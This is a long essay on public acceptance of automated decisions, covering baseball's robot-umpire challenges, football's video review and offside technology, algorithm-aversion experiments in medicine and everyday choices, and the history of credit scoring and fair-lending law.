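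By mid-June players had made 4,452 challenges and won 53.3% of them, according to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026). The rate was similar over the full season. Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026) reports 10,557 challenges, or 4.35 per game, and 5,686 overturned calls. Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%.

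Players challenge the calls that look wrong, so this does not mean umpires are wrong half the time. Players also leave many wrong calls unchallenged. Deseret News (2026) cites an account on X that counted 850 missed calls in the first week, of which challenges corrected 155. *Challenge or Pass?* (2026) describes a game in which Starling Marte of the Kansas City Royals took a third strike with two runners on base. Public tracking data put the pitch outside the machine's zone, but Marte did not challenge, so the call stood and the inning ended.

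Players were more willing to risk a doubtful challenge when more was at stake. By Baseball Reference's count, they won 59% of challenges to the first pitch of a turn at bat, but only 38% with a full count, when the next ball or strike ends the turn.

Walks ended between 8.2% and 8.7% of turns at bat in every season from 2021 to 2025 (Fox News, 2026). In the spring of 2026 they ended between 9.4% and 9.9%, the highest share since 1950 on some counts. The challenges themselves cannot easily explain the rise. By mid-June, catchers and pitchers had turned 1,395 balls into strikes, while batters had turned only 978 strikes into balls, so the challenges' direct effect, if anything, favoured pitchers.

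The more likely cause is a change in the calls that nobody challenged. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, studied 4.1 million called pitches from 2015 to 2026. They found that in 2026 the edge of the zone umpires called moved towards the machine's by more than earlier trends would predict. After an overturned call, umpires adjusted their next calls near the same edge, though the adjustment did not reliably last until their next game. The league changed the official zone and introduced challenges at the same time, so the study can't separate the effect of the new zone from the effect of umpires trying to avoid embarrassment. Tennis umpires also changed their calls once a machine could overrule them, even though the lines on the court had not moved.

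Korea helps to separate the effect of automation from the effect of the zone. A machine calls every pitch there, yet in Cho and Lee's data walks went from 8.9% in 2023 to 9.0% in 2024, 8.9% in 2025 and 9.2% in 2026. The Korean and American leagues differ in other ways, but American walks seem to have risen because the league chose a smaller zone. The pitcher Paul Sewald complained in KAFE about the smaller zone and said that the league had wanted more people on base. His complaint was about the rule, and a league that used only human umpires could have provoked it by redrawing the zone.

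Otherwise the reception was warm. The Washington Times (2026) reported near-unanimous praise in the first week, and described 40,000 people in Cincinnati cheering as Eugenio Suárez overturned two third strikes in a row. The few disputes were mostly about decisions people still made. In TSN's *What we’ve learned so far about ABS*, Kansas City manager Matt Quatraro objected that some umpires accepted a late tap of the helmet and others did not.

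Major League Baseball kept some of its umpires' discretion by using the machine only for challenges. Lee and colleagues found that American umpires still adjusted their calls to the count in 2026, whereas Cho and Lee could no longer detect such adjustments in Korea. Framing also lost some of its value in America, and TSN put the drop at nearly 20% among the best catchers by mid-May. In Korea, it became indistinguishable from luck.

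Losing this discretion affected Korean players surprisingly little. Cho and Lee estimate that framing was worth a few runs per catcher in a season, and the favour shown to stars about one run each. Pitchers soon learned to throw higher, where the machine called more strikes, but batters did not detectably change when they swung. The small effect may be one reason baseball accepted the machine so easily, though the study did not measure opinions.

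### Video review in football

Football changed much less about who decides. The video assistant referee, or VAR, is a person with access to match footage who can advise the referee, but the referee makes the final decision. Helberger and Zarouali, in *‘Voetbal Hoort niet bij Robots’*, quote the protocol, which allows help only for a "clear and obvious error" or a serious missed incident, and only over goals, penalties, direct red cards and mistaken identity. They also cite sport scientists at KU Leuven, who analysed more than 800 matches and found that video review raised the accuracy of refereeing decisions from 93% to nearly 99%.

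Much of the anger at VAR is therefore about decisions made by people, not machines. Footage may show that a defender touched an attacker's leg, but whether the contact deserves a penalty is still a matter of opinion. The "clear and obvious" standard requires another opinion, about how wrong the referee was. A supporter who agreed with the referee can reasonably ask why a second person's view should count for more.

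Offside is different because it has a factual answer. An attacker in the opponents' half is offside if, when a teammate plays the ball, any part of the attacker's body that can legally score is nearer the goal line than both the ball and the second-last defender. In semi-automated offside, cameras track the ball and points on each player's body, software works out their positions at the kick, and a video official confirms the result before the referee announces it.

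A linesman has to watch the kick and the line of defenders at once, and can't see a difference of two centimetres. In practice, attackers used to be offside when they looked offside. The effect was much the same as a margin in the rule, although linesmen weren't deliberately being lenient. Exact measurement removed that margin. The offside law is meant to stop attackers from waiting near the goal. An attacker whose toe is a centimetre ahead breaks the law without doing that, much as the dropping curveball was a strike that nobody could fairly expect a batter to hit.

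The measurement also has limits. If an attacker and a defender run in opposite directions at five metres a second each, the gap between them changes by 20 cm in the fiftieth of a second between two ordinary television pictures, so an official could reverse the decision by choosing the next picture. Faster cameras reduce this problem. But a foot also stays on the ball for about a hundredth of a second, long enough for the gap to change by 10 cm, so someone has to decide which instant of the kick counts, which linesmen never had to do.

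### Discretion, delay and the human referee

In April and May 2021, Helberger and Zarouali asked 1,009 Dutch people to choose whether a human or an AI referee was fairer; 53% chose the human and 47% the AI. Those who chose the human mostly mentioned judging the context (181 answers) or letting emotion play a part in the decision (107), and another 24 mentioned making exceptions. Those who chose the AI mostly mentioned its lack of bias (230). One respondent preferred a human for fouls, where the "spirit of the match" matters, and a machine for whether a ball is in or out.

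These answers support the idea that people value a referee's discretion, at least in judging how players behave. They are weaker evidence about what people will accept, since about 62% said they were at least rather likely to accept an AI referee's decision, and 77% would accept a human's decision made with AI support. The attitudes also look unsettled. About 72% agreed that sport is human and referees should be too, but only 35% agreed that an AI should not judge human athletes, and as many disagreed. At least a tenth of the sample agreed both that the human should have the last word and that the AI always should.

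The survey can't settle the argument about offside because none of its ten statements on the reasons for preferring one kind of referee concerned delay. Baseball's rulings take less than ten seconds each and add up to under a minute in an average game. A football review can hold up play for several minutes. It often comes after a goal, and because goals are rare, it upsets supporters to have to stop celebrating and wait.

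England's Premier League has used goal-line technology since 2013 to show the referee at once whether the whole ball has crossed the line. It is as strict as offside technology, since a ball a few millimetres short is not a goal however good the shot, yet it has provoked little of the same anger. So exactness alone is not enough to upset people. This doesn't prove that delay is to blame for the anger over offside, because a goal means that the ball crossed the line, so measuring exactly serves the purpose of that rule as well as its wording.

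Some critics think that machines spoil sport by removing the drama of human error. Helberger and Zarouali found some support for this view. About 52% of their respondents agreed that opposing the referee's decisions is part of the game, and only 26% thought AI referees would make matches more fun to watch. Baseball suggests that the effect depends on how reviews are run. A player starts the review, the crowd sees the result, and the machine's ruling ends the argument, so the review has become part of the entertainment. In football, an official whom the crowd can't see usually starts the review, and another person may then have to interpret the footage.

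Football could learn from baseball's years of adjustment and build a margin into the offside line. Wang and colleagues point out that many speed cameras fine drivers only when they are several miles an hour over the limit. With a 10 cm margin, the wait for a decision would be no shorter, and there would still be close calls because some attackers would be 10.1 cm ahead. But those attackers would at least look offside to the people watching.

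## When people want their own case considered: the experiments

The Dutch respondents who preferred a human referee mostly wanted someone to judge the context. Psychologists and legal scholars have run hundreds of experiments on when people prefer a person's judgment to a machine's, or the reverse. A preference for the person is called algorithm aversion, and a preference for the machine is called algorithm appreciation. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, point out that researchers use "aversion" even when the machine is less accurate than the person or nobody knows which is more accurate. Aversion looks like a mistake only when the machine is more accurate, so an experiment that finds it doesn't necessarily show that people are irrational.

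### Watching a machine make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people could earn money by choosing the better forecaster. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They read short profiles of real past applicants, with facts such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted how each student had ranked among classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts. Before the paid round, some participants watched the model make 15 predictions and learned the true result each time. Others made 15 predictions of their own, a third group saw both, and a fourth group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether the model's next ten predictions or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

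People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it, although it was the better forecaster. Participants' average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's in forecasts about the students, and 90% to 97% larger when they ranked American states by airline passengers. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both forecasters saw the model do better, yet people who saw both were among the least likely to choose it. In the first study, people rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 if they had seen no forecasts and 2.49 if they had watched only the model. Seeing their own errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

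Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seemed to find the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them some advice, and let them guess again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Half the participants read that it was the average guess of people in an earlier study, and half read that an algorithm had calculated it from those people's guesses. Both descriptions were true, since averaging is a simple algorithm. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely, participants moved an average of 0.45 when the advice was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would typically have moved to 152 in the first case and 149 in the second.

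The same preference appeared when people forecast how high songs would rank in the charts and how attractive one stranger would find another. Logg and colleagues also asked other researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and those researchers expected participants to be averse to the algorithm. The preference weakened when participants had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals, who make forecasts for a living, relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result, like the clinicians who ignored Meehl's formulas.

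The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that in the earlier studies, participants who had not seen the model perform also chose it more often than they chose a human. So people seem fairly willing to trust a machine at first, but they lose confidence quickly after seeing it make mistakes. This fits the greater doubt about electronic line calling on clay, where players can look at the ball's mark. But Wimbledon kept its system after the failures of 2025 because the club, not the players, made the choice.

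### Capability and personal treatment

Qin and colleagues (2025) tried to reconcile these results in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human at the task and see no need for the decision to be tailored to an individual, and that people prefer the human if either condition fails.

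The results are given as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. When both conditions held, d was 0.27 in favour of AI. Otherwise it was −0.50, a preference for humans. If people rated their willingness to accept a decision from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 1.5, a d of 0.27 would put AI about 0.4 points above the human, and a d of −0.50 would put it 0.75 points below. The ratings overlap a lot in both cases, so many individuals would go against the average. If the scores follow a bell curve and d is −0.50, a randomly chosen rating of the human would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI about 64% of the time.

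In the paper's supplement, Qin and colleagues split the tasks at the median for both AI's perceived capability and the perceived need for personal treatment. Where AI rated as more capable, d was 0.20 for tasks that people thought needed little personal treatment and −0.36 for tasks they thought needed more. Where AI rated as less capable, the figures were −0.70 and −0.40, so a need for personal treatment did not add to the aversion. People may not want a machine that they think is bad at the job, whatever the job is. The wish for personal treatment seems to matter mainly once a machine is good, which makes it more relevant now than when most of these studies took place.

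The theory predicts average results much better than the results of single studies. Even in the most favourable group of tasks, the interval expected to contain 80% of future studies' effects ran from −0.26 to 0.66, so a new study there could easily find mild aversion. The newest article in the meta-analysis dates from 2022, before most people had used a capable chatbot. People may still feel the need for personal treatment, but their opinions of what AI can do have probably changed a great deal since then.

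Dietvorst and colleagues' results only partly fit this account. The participants were forecasting how strangers had done, so none of them needed personal treatment. Seeing the model's errors made them think it less capable, which would explain some of their aversion to it. But most of those who were equally confident in the model and the human still bet on the human.

### Patients who think they are different

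The clearest evidence on personal treatment comes from medicine. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) found that people were less likely to use healthcare from an AI than from a human and would pay less for it. The paper traced this to "uniqueness neglect", which NYU's *Patients trust doctors over medical AI* (2019) describes as a concern that AI is less able than a human to account for a patient's unique characteristics and circumstances. This resembles Meehl's example of the professor's broken leg, except that here the patient worries that the formula will miss something.

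Longoni and colleagues tested that explanation in several of the later experiments. The resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unusual. It disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the care was for someone else, and when the AI only supported a human's decision. The result about other people's care is the strongest evidence for the explanation, because a general distrust of medical software should apply to a stranger's treatment too.

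Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) objected in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* that the original team had overstated the resistance. In three of the experiments, participants compared two providers on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the second provider. When the second provider was an AI with a better record than the human, average ratings ranged from 4.64 to 5.97. People preferred the AI when it was better, though less strongly than they preferred a better human.

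Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, replied that they had never claimed that people always reject medical AI. In their view, patients weigh their dislike of a machine against accuracy and price, and a large enough gap in performance can outweigh that dislike. In one of their experiments, people chose among providers that differed in all three. Whether the provider was human mattered most, accuracy came a close second and price a distant third. But accuracy varied only between 81% and 87%, and a wider range would probably have made it matter more. The two sides agree on the facts, and both give an institution with a much better machine some reason to expect that patients will accept it.

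Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* that people resist medical AI partly because it seems like a black box and partly because they wrongly think they understand how human doctors decide. Patients who want an explanation of a machine's decision may therefore be comparing it with a doctor whose reasoning is nearly as hidden.

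### Tasks that seem objective

In *Let the Machine Decide*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) ran six experiments with over 56,000 participants and found that people trust algorithms more with tasks that seem objective, meaning based on measurable facts, than with tasks that seem to depend on opinion or intuition. In one experiment, they placed real advertisements for financial and dating advice from either a human or an algorithm. For financial advice, about 1.8% of viewers clicked on the advertisement for the human and 1.6% on the one for the algorithm. For dating advice, the figures were 2.1% and 0.5%.

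Logg and colleagues' participants readily took an algorithm's advice about attraction, but they were predicting how one stranger would see another. People who click on a dating advertisement want advice about their own lives. This difference fits the finding that patients' resistance to automated care disappears when the care is for someone else. But the comparison is between separate experiments, and clicking on an advertisement differs from revising an estimate.

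Castelo and colleagues measured how objective a task seems to people, which is easy to change and is not the same as whether its answer can be checked. They asked people to predict a stock index, telling some that share prices follow numerical indicators and others that feelings and intuition drive them. The first group relied on an algorithm nearly twice as much as the second, with scores of 0.41 and 0.22, although the answer was equally checkable in both cases. The difference nearly disappeared when participants first read that algorithms could make art and music and understand emotions.

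This suggests that a checkable answer does not help much until people realize that the task has one. Castelo and colleagues also report that evidence that an algorithm performs better persuades people less when the task seems subjective. That might partly explain why clinical psychologists could dismiss Meehl's comparisons.

### Is the aversion fading?

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from two decades of consumer experiments with 76,142 participants. The average d was −0.21, a small preference against AI, which would be about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale above. Responses were more negative in transport and public safety than in business and management, and they became less negative over time. In the most recent years the average was close to zero, especially for judgments of the AI's competence.

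The gap was also smaller in studies with more realistic conditions, so much of the aversion in the literature may come from how researchers ask the question. In Antoniou's *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (2025), people evaluated answers to economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. They did not systematically favour the human answers.

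The two meta-analyses disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms without a body, while Zehnle and colleagues found that robots drew the most negative responses. The analyses included different studies, and robots do tasks as different as serving food and driving cars, so the contradiction may come from the mix of tasks. This disagreement is a reason not to rely much on the finer distinctions in either analysis. They agree more on the main point, that the average hides large differences between tasks.

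### Choosing a judge for an everyday decision

Most of these experiments concern advice or services, and people can ignore advice. But Bambauer and Risch, in *Worse Than Human?*, asked about decisions that bind the person concerned. They paid Americans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to read one of four vignettes in which someone was about to decide whether the respondent would win a coffee shop gift card, pay a traffic fine, get a bank loan or join a clinical trial of a promising treatment. They collected 3,971 usable answers from more than 4,300.

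The survey randomly assigned each respondent a human or an algorithm as decision-maker, then described both. Each had a high, low or unknown error rate. The algorithm was either as fast as the human or faster, and offered either the same terms or better ones, such as a fine of $200 instead of $300. The better terms applied only if the decision favored the respondent. Respondents could then keep their assigned decision-maker or switch to the other.

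When both error rates were unknown and the price and speed were equal, 65% chose the human. This preference was easy to shift. Averaged over all the error rates, the share choosing the algorithm was:

| | Same speed as the human | Faster than the human |
|---|---|---|
| Same price or benefit | 38% | 47% |
| Better price or benefit | 57% | 66% |

Overall, 52.2% chose the algorithm, and Bambauer and Risch conclude that people are more receptive to algorithms than most legal scholars assume. But that figure averages four situations, three of which gave the algorithm an advantage, and the survey never offered a human who was cheaper or faster. The figure would have been lower if the survey had given humans equal advantages. The 38% is a better guide to what people prefer when the algorithm offers no advantage. The rest of the table shows how small an advantage it takes to change their minds.

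Accuracy mattered too. When one decision-maker had a high error rate and the other a low one, at least 74% chose the more accurate. When the algorithm was the less accurate one, 17% chose it at the same price, and 34% chose it when it offered better terms. Whether the decision-maker could see private information, such as credit reports, made no detectable difference.

The initial assignment had a surprisingly strong effect. Among respondents who started with an algorithm, 62% kept it, and 58% of those who started with a human kept the human. When price and speed were equal, 48% of those assigned to the algorithm stayed with it, but only 28% of those assigned to a human switched to the algorithm. An institution chooses the default for everyone and often allows no switch, so installing a machine may produce some of the acceptance. However, respondents in a survey that pays fifty cents lose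 little by keeping their assignment, and a person facing a large fine might make more effort to switch.

Choices also varied by scenario. People chose the algorithm 58% of the time for the loan, 56% for the gift card, 50% for the clinical trial and 44% for the traffic fine. Bambauer and Risch attribute this to people wanting a human when more depends on the decision. The order does not fit that explanation very well, because a bank loan or a place in a clinical trial surely matters more than a $250 fine. In a pilot survey, respondents were also no keener on a human for a criminal charge than for a traffic offence.

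Discretion may explain it better. In the traffic story, the respondent had made a "rolling stop", slowing almost to a halt at a stop sign as most drivers do. The rule, applied exactly, required upholding the fine, so the respondent's best hope was someone willing to overlook a small breach. The survey did not test this explanation, but football attackers a centimetre offside were in much the same position.

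### When nobody mentions price or speed

Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, got a less favourable result for machines. They surveyed 777 people in the United States between April and August 2025. Each participant read one of four scenarios and rated how acceptable it would be for a human, and for an automated system, to make the assessment. The table shows the share who found each assessor at least somewhat acceptable.

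| Scenario | Human | Automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Job applications | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| Mortgage | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% |
| Medical insurance | 49% | 48% |

The preference for humans was large for jobs and mortgages, small for prison sentences and absent for insurance. Bosri and colleagues' participants rated each option separately and had no reason to think that the machine would be cheaper or quicker. In Bambauer and Risch's earlier survey, 62% chose the human when the price and speed were the same, so the two surveys agree fairly well about people's starting preference. They differ mainly in whether they offered people something in exchange for giving it up, which would explain why 58% in the earlier survey chose an algorithm for a bank loan.

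Participants' written reasons are about as close as this literature comes to the wish for an individual hearing. For mortgages, they mentioned young adults, immigrants and gig workers without a long credit history, and applicants who had once looked risky but were now doing better. They thought a person could notice such things and override the data. But they had many of the same fears about humans, including racial prejudice, bad moods and employees under pressure to meet quotas, and some valued the machine because it would "take emotions out of the equation".

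### What a vignette leaves out

These experiments measure individual preference, which is only one part of acceptance. A survey respondent picks a decision-maker as an individual, whereas a bank or a court picks one for thousands of people and has to deal with those who object. Up to a quarter of Bambauer and Risch's respondents chose the human even when the algorithm was much more accurate. A quarter of a tournament's players or a country's defendants could sustain a serious protest, or they could grumble and comply, and vignette experiments don't show which would happen.

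Respondents also choose before they know the result, but people facing real decisions often start to care who decided only after they have lost. Bambauer and Risch saw a small example of this by accident. Their survey software automatically rejected workers who failed an attention check, and those workers lost their fifty-cent payment. More than twenty of them wrote to ask a human to overrule the software, even though they worked online for a living or for extra money and might have been expected to be comfortable with algorithms.

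People making a hypothetical choice also don't have to live with the result. Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation of AI in what people said than in what they did, which suggests that surveys could overstate acceptance. But Zehnle and colleagues found less aversion in more realistic studies, which suggests the opposite. Sunstein and Gaffe treat the gap between hypothetical situations and real life as an open question, and that seems right. Other experiments measure whether people think a procedure with an AI judge is unfair, which is different from whether they prefer a human.

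Vignettes usually describe a human and a machine with no history, so respondents have to imagine the institution. This was difficult in Bosri and colleagues' prison scenario, because a company decided the length of the sentence, with no judge or court involved. The human's low rating may reflect dislike of that arrangement more than any view about human judgment. The insurance scenario was closer to ordinary life, and it was the only one in which the human had no advantage. Some participants suspected that an insurer's employee under pressure to meet quotas would treat people unfairly, and customers who believe this have little reason to want a person to review their file.

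## When the human decision-maker is distrusted: credit scoring

The American historian Theodore Porter based a general theory on the kind of distrust some people feel towards an insurer's staff. *Trust in Numbers* (Porter, 1995, reissued 2020) argues that officials and professionals turned to strict calculation because of political and social pressure, whereas the usual explanation for the prestige of numbers is their success in the natural sciences.

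### Porter's argument

Porter thinks that experts who are left alone rely on judgment, adapting their methods to each case and sometimes making exceptions. Colleagues who know each other well see nothing wrong with that. It becomes a problem when outsiders such as investors, rival agencies or a suspicious public take an interest, because they can't easily tell an expert's judgment from favouritism. Experts with enough standing can ask for trust and get it, but weaker ones give up their discretion and adopt explicit rules, so that any two of them would reach the same number.

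Porter calls the authority that comes from following such rules mechanical objectivity. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), he describes the influence it gave economists as "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence". People accept the number because whoever calculated it seems to have had no say in it. Porter sees advantages in this as well as drawbacks. In an interview with the magazine Triple Canopy, he warned against idealising a welfare system in which a few people hand out benefits according to their own judgment of who needs them, which would be especially bad for anyone they saw as different.

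His account contrasts Victorian Britain with the United States between the wars. In Britain, the government tried to impose standard accounting methods on insurance firms after serious scandals in the industry. Accountants and actuaries, who calculate insurance risks, asked the public to rely on their skill. According to *In Numbers We Trust* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1997), Jerome Ravetz's review of the book, they also argued that too much openness would alarm people needlessly. They kept their discretion, and regulation continued through private understandings. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants made a similar case, that accountancy was an art of interpretation and that the figures alone often misled. They lost, and the profession had to set up its own standards board to stop a federal agency from dictating everything.

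Outsiders had grounds for distrust in both countries, so the difference must lie in how well each profession could resist. This ability is hard to measure independently. Porter suggests defining an elite as those entitled to exercise discretion over matters of public interest, which makes it true by definition that elites keep their discretion.

His history of the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways, is better evidence, because the rules got stricter as opponents attacked. A 1936 law required the benefits of a flood-control project to exceed its costs, but the congressmen who checked the calculations mostly wanted projects for their own districts. Then railways and electricity companies, which stood to lose business, sent people to the hearings to challenge the calculations. The Corps also fought another federal agency for more than a decade over a dam on the Kings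 River in California, and each side used its own method and got a different answer. The government eventually established uniform methods.

American consumer lending is a good test of the theory. Loan officers once used their own judgment, many applicants had reason to distrust them, and formulas largely replaced them.

### Adding up an applicant

Poon (2007), in *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit*, traces the formula back to a printed sheet of cardboard. A clerk asked the applicant each question, looked up the answer on the card, wrote down the points, and then added them up. If the total reached a cutoff set by managers, the applicant got the loan. The card below is an invented example for an applicant who rents her home, moved there last year, has had the same job for eight years, has one bank account and has never paid a debt late.

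| Question | Points on the card | Her points | Average for applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | Owns 30, rents 15 | 15 | 22 |
| Time at address | Under 2 years 10, 2 to 5 years 20, longer 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Time in job | Under 2 years 10, 2 to 5 years 20, longer 35 | 35 | 25 |
| Bank accounts | None 5, one 25, two or more 35 | 25 | 28 |
| Past debts | Never late 50, sometimes late 15 | 50 | 47 |
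| Total | | 135 | 142 |

The cutoff is 140, so she misses by five points. Her steady job partly makes up for her recent move. Banks once used "knock-out" rules to pick people for credit card offers. Under those rules, her job could not have made up for her move, because failing any one requirement ruled a person out.

The points come from the records of past borrowers. Suppose the odds of repayment were twice as high for homeowners as for otherwise similar renters, and the card gives owners 15 more points. If every 15-point difference means the odds double, adding points has the same effect as multiplying odds. This was useful because the first cards were for small-town clerks who had no calculators.

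If a score of 140 means odds of 10 to 1 that the borrower will repay, and the odds double every 15 points, an applicant who scores 135 has odds of about 7.9 to 1. Her chance of default is 11.2%, against 9.1% for someone at the cutoff of 140. If a repaid loan earns the lender $200 and a default costs it $2,000, the lender breaks even at odds of 10 to 1, so it would expect to lose about $46 by lending to her. But about 89 out of 100 people with her score would have repaid, and they can't prove it, because nobody sees what a refused applicant would have done.

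### From the loan officer to a shared score

Before credit scoring, a loan officer typically read the file, often met the applicant, and judged their character as well as their income. Credit bureaus, which collect borrowers' records, sometimes asked neighbours for gossip. According to myFICO, a consumer site run by the main scoring company, lenders who gave women credit at all might discount their income by as much as half. The company has an interest in making the old system look bad, but Congress had the same concern.

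The scoring company began as Fair, Isaac & Company, founded in California in 1956 by two operations researchers, William Fair and Earl Isaac. They wrote to fifty of the country's largest consumer lenders offering a system for choosing customers. Only one replied, a St. Louis finance company called American Investment. Fair, Isaac installed its first scorecards there in 1958, and by 1960 it had built a system for all 800 of the lender's offices.

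In 1974 Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which at first targeted discrimination against women and married people. Amendments soon added race, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. Regulation B, which implements the Act, divides lenders' methods into two kinds. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 202.2 Definitions* (2022), a scoring system counts as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" if it meets four conditions. It must use data comparing creditworthy and uncreditworthy people who applied within a reasonable recent period. Its purpose must be to judge creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests. It must be developed with accepted statistical methods and retested periodically. Any other method is "judgmental", including an experienced officer's opinion.

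The drafters defined a qualifying scoring system in order to govern the use of age, according to BankersOnline, a site for bank compliance staff. That purpose is narrower than the official endorsement of scoring that some accounts see in the definition. A lender whose system qualifies may score age directly, as long as applicants aged 62 and over don't lose points for it, while an officer using judgment has less freedom to consider age. Lenders could go on using judgment, but the regulation set a standard for a good formula and none for a good loan officer.

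Each early scorecard was built from one lender's files, so an applicant refused by one lender might pass at the next. But in the 1980s, Fair, Isaac began building models from the credit bureaus' data. In 1989, when only three national bureaus were left, it launched the general-purpose FICO score, which a lender could buy for almost anyone with a credit record. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies chartered by Congress, released programs for judging mortgage applications. These used the credit record along with facts such as income and the size of the deposit, then either approved the loan or referred it to a human underwriter. Lenders had good reason to use the programs because, as the St. Louis Fed explains, Freddie Mac buys home loans from lenders and turns them into securities for investors, so lenders want to make loans they can sell.

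### Why lenders switched

Scorecards came sixteen years before the Act, so applicants' distrust of loan officers can't have started the shift to scoring. Fair, Isaac sold scorecards as a way to cut defaults without lending less, or to lend more without adding defaults. A custom card cost about $32,000 to develop. Credit reports cost two or three dollars each, and a good card let lenders decide some cases without a report, so the savings on reports sometimes covered the full cost of the card.

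But Meehl's formulas were cheap too, and most psychologists ignored them. The difference is probably that psychologists chose their own methods, whereas a finance company's managers bore the losses on bad loans and could tell clerks in 800 offices to use the card. This partly fits Porter's theory, since the clerks were too weak to keep their discretion, but their own bosses overruled them, not outsiders. Porter notes that mental testing in schools similarly strengthened principals at the expense of teachers.

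Repayment is also easier to check than most predictions about people. A lender learns from its own accounts who paid, usually within a couple of years, so managers could see whether the scorecard worked. The result still depended on how the firm defined a bad borrower. Some firms counted a borrower as bad after one missed payment, while others waited until the borrower had paid nothing for three months. Refused applicants left no repayment record, so a lender could find out that it had approved the wrong people more easily than that it had refused the wrong ones.

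These advantages better explain why lenders wanted scoring than why borrowers put up with it. Borrowers had little choice, because by the 1990s avoiding lenders that used scores meant giving up much of the available credit. Some may also have preferred a formula to a prejudiced loan officer, as some of Bosri and colleagues' participants did, but that survey took place in 2025 and doesn't show what borrowers thought in 1975.

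Porter's theory explains the later history better. After 1974, a lender accused of discrimination needed to show how it had reached a decision, which is much easier with a scorecard than with an officer's impression. Sally Taylor, a vice president of FICO, told Marketplace in *The history of credit score algorithms* that the algorithm let lenders decide consistently and monitor how much better their decisions were. Porter calls quantification a "technology of distance", and the mortgage market is an example, since an investor who buys thousands of mortgages has never met the officers who approved them and has no reason to trust their judgment.

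The theory fits the banks themselves less well. They were powerful, and the law did not force them to score applicants. Loan officers had to follow the rule, but the bank could change the cutoff whenever its plans changed.

### Did scoring widen access?

In 2003, Congress asked the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to investigate the effects of credit scoring. The *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) combined the credit records of 301,536 anonymous people with demographic data from the Social Security Administration. Comparing each person's records from June 2003 and December 2004 showed who had fallen seriously behind on payments in between.

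Credit had become easier to get over the previous quarter-century, for the population as a whole and for the major racial and ethnic groups. The report concluded that scoring had probably helped, because it made applications quick and cheap to assess and let lenders compete for each other's customers. The direct evidence was thin, partly because scoring had been widespread for so long. There was no compelling evidence that scoring had helped any one group much more than the others.

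Poon's history suggests how scoring could have widened access to credit. Once Fair, Isaac could score people from credit bureau records, banks stopped waiting for applications and mailed offers to strangers. One of the company's analysts said this gave credit to people who would not have dared to walk into a bank and ask. Poon adds that banks were offering cards to people who had never wanted one, so wider access was not always a benefit.

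People without a usable credit record got no score. Recent immigrants often had short records that looked like those of young people, and their scores were somewhat lower than their later repayment justified. The Federal Reserve suggested collecting information on rent, regular bills and foreign credit histories.

### Did it carry old discrimination forward?

Black and Hispanic people had lower scores on average than non-Hispanic white and Asian people. Within every group, people with higher scores fell behind less often, so the scores predicted repayment. The staff then looked for hidden proxies, meaning facts that earn points only because they correlate with race. They built their own scoring model and recalculated its weights using people of a single race, and the scores hardly changed. A fact that had only stood in for race would have lost its weight in a sample where everyone was the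 same race.

The staff did find that the length of a person's credit history partly stood in for age, and that this slightly lowered older people's scores. Length of credit history also predicted repayment in its own right, so dropping it would have made the model less accurate. The remedy they found was to keep it but give it the weight it had in a model that took age out of the comparison.

The study also found that Black borrowers fell behind more often than others with the same score, which suggests that the scores did not understate how likely they were to repay. But they also seemed to pay somewhat higher interest on car and instalment loans than white borrowers with the same score, and higher interest makes a loan harder to repay. The staff had no data on wealth, employment or education, so they could not say how much of the difference came from the lenders. A journal published the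 findings as *Credit Scoring and Its Effects on the Availability and Affordability of Credit*, along with a commentary by Calvin Bradford that pointed out flaws in the study.

Even a sound test for proxies can't settle whether the data still reflect old discrimination. Suppose a bank refused a family a mortgage in 1960 because they were Black. Their children inherited less, had less to fall back on when they lost a job, and missed more payments. A score based on those missed payments is accurate and doesn't use race, but it still passes on part of the harm. Early scorecards were also built only from data on people whom loan officers had accepted, so they reproduced some of the officers' choices. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from lawyers in a case described below, puts the gap in homeownership between Black and white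 Americans at 30 percentage points in 2022, wider than in 1960. Lending is only one of many causes, but formulas haven't closed the gap.

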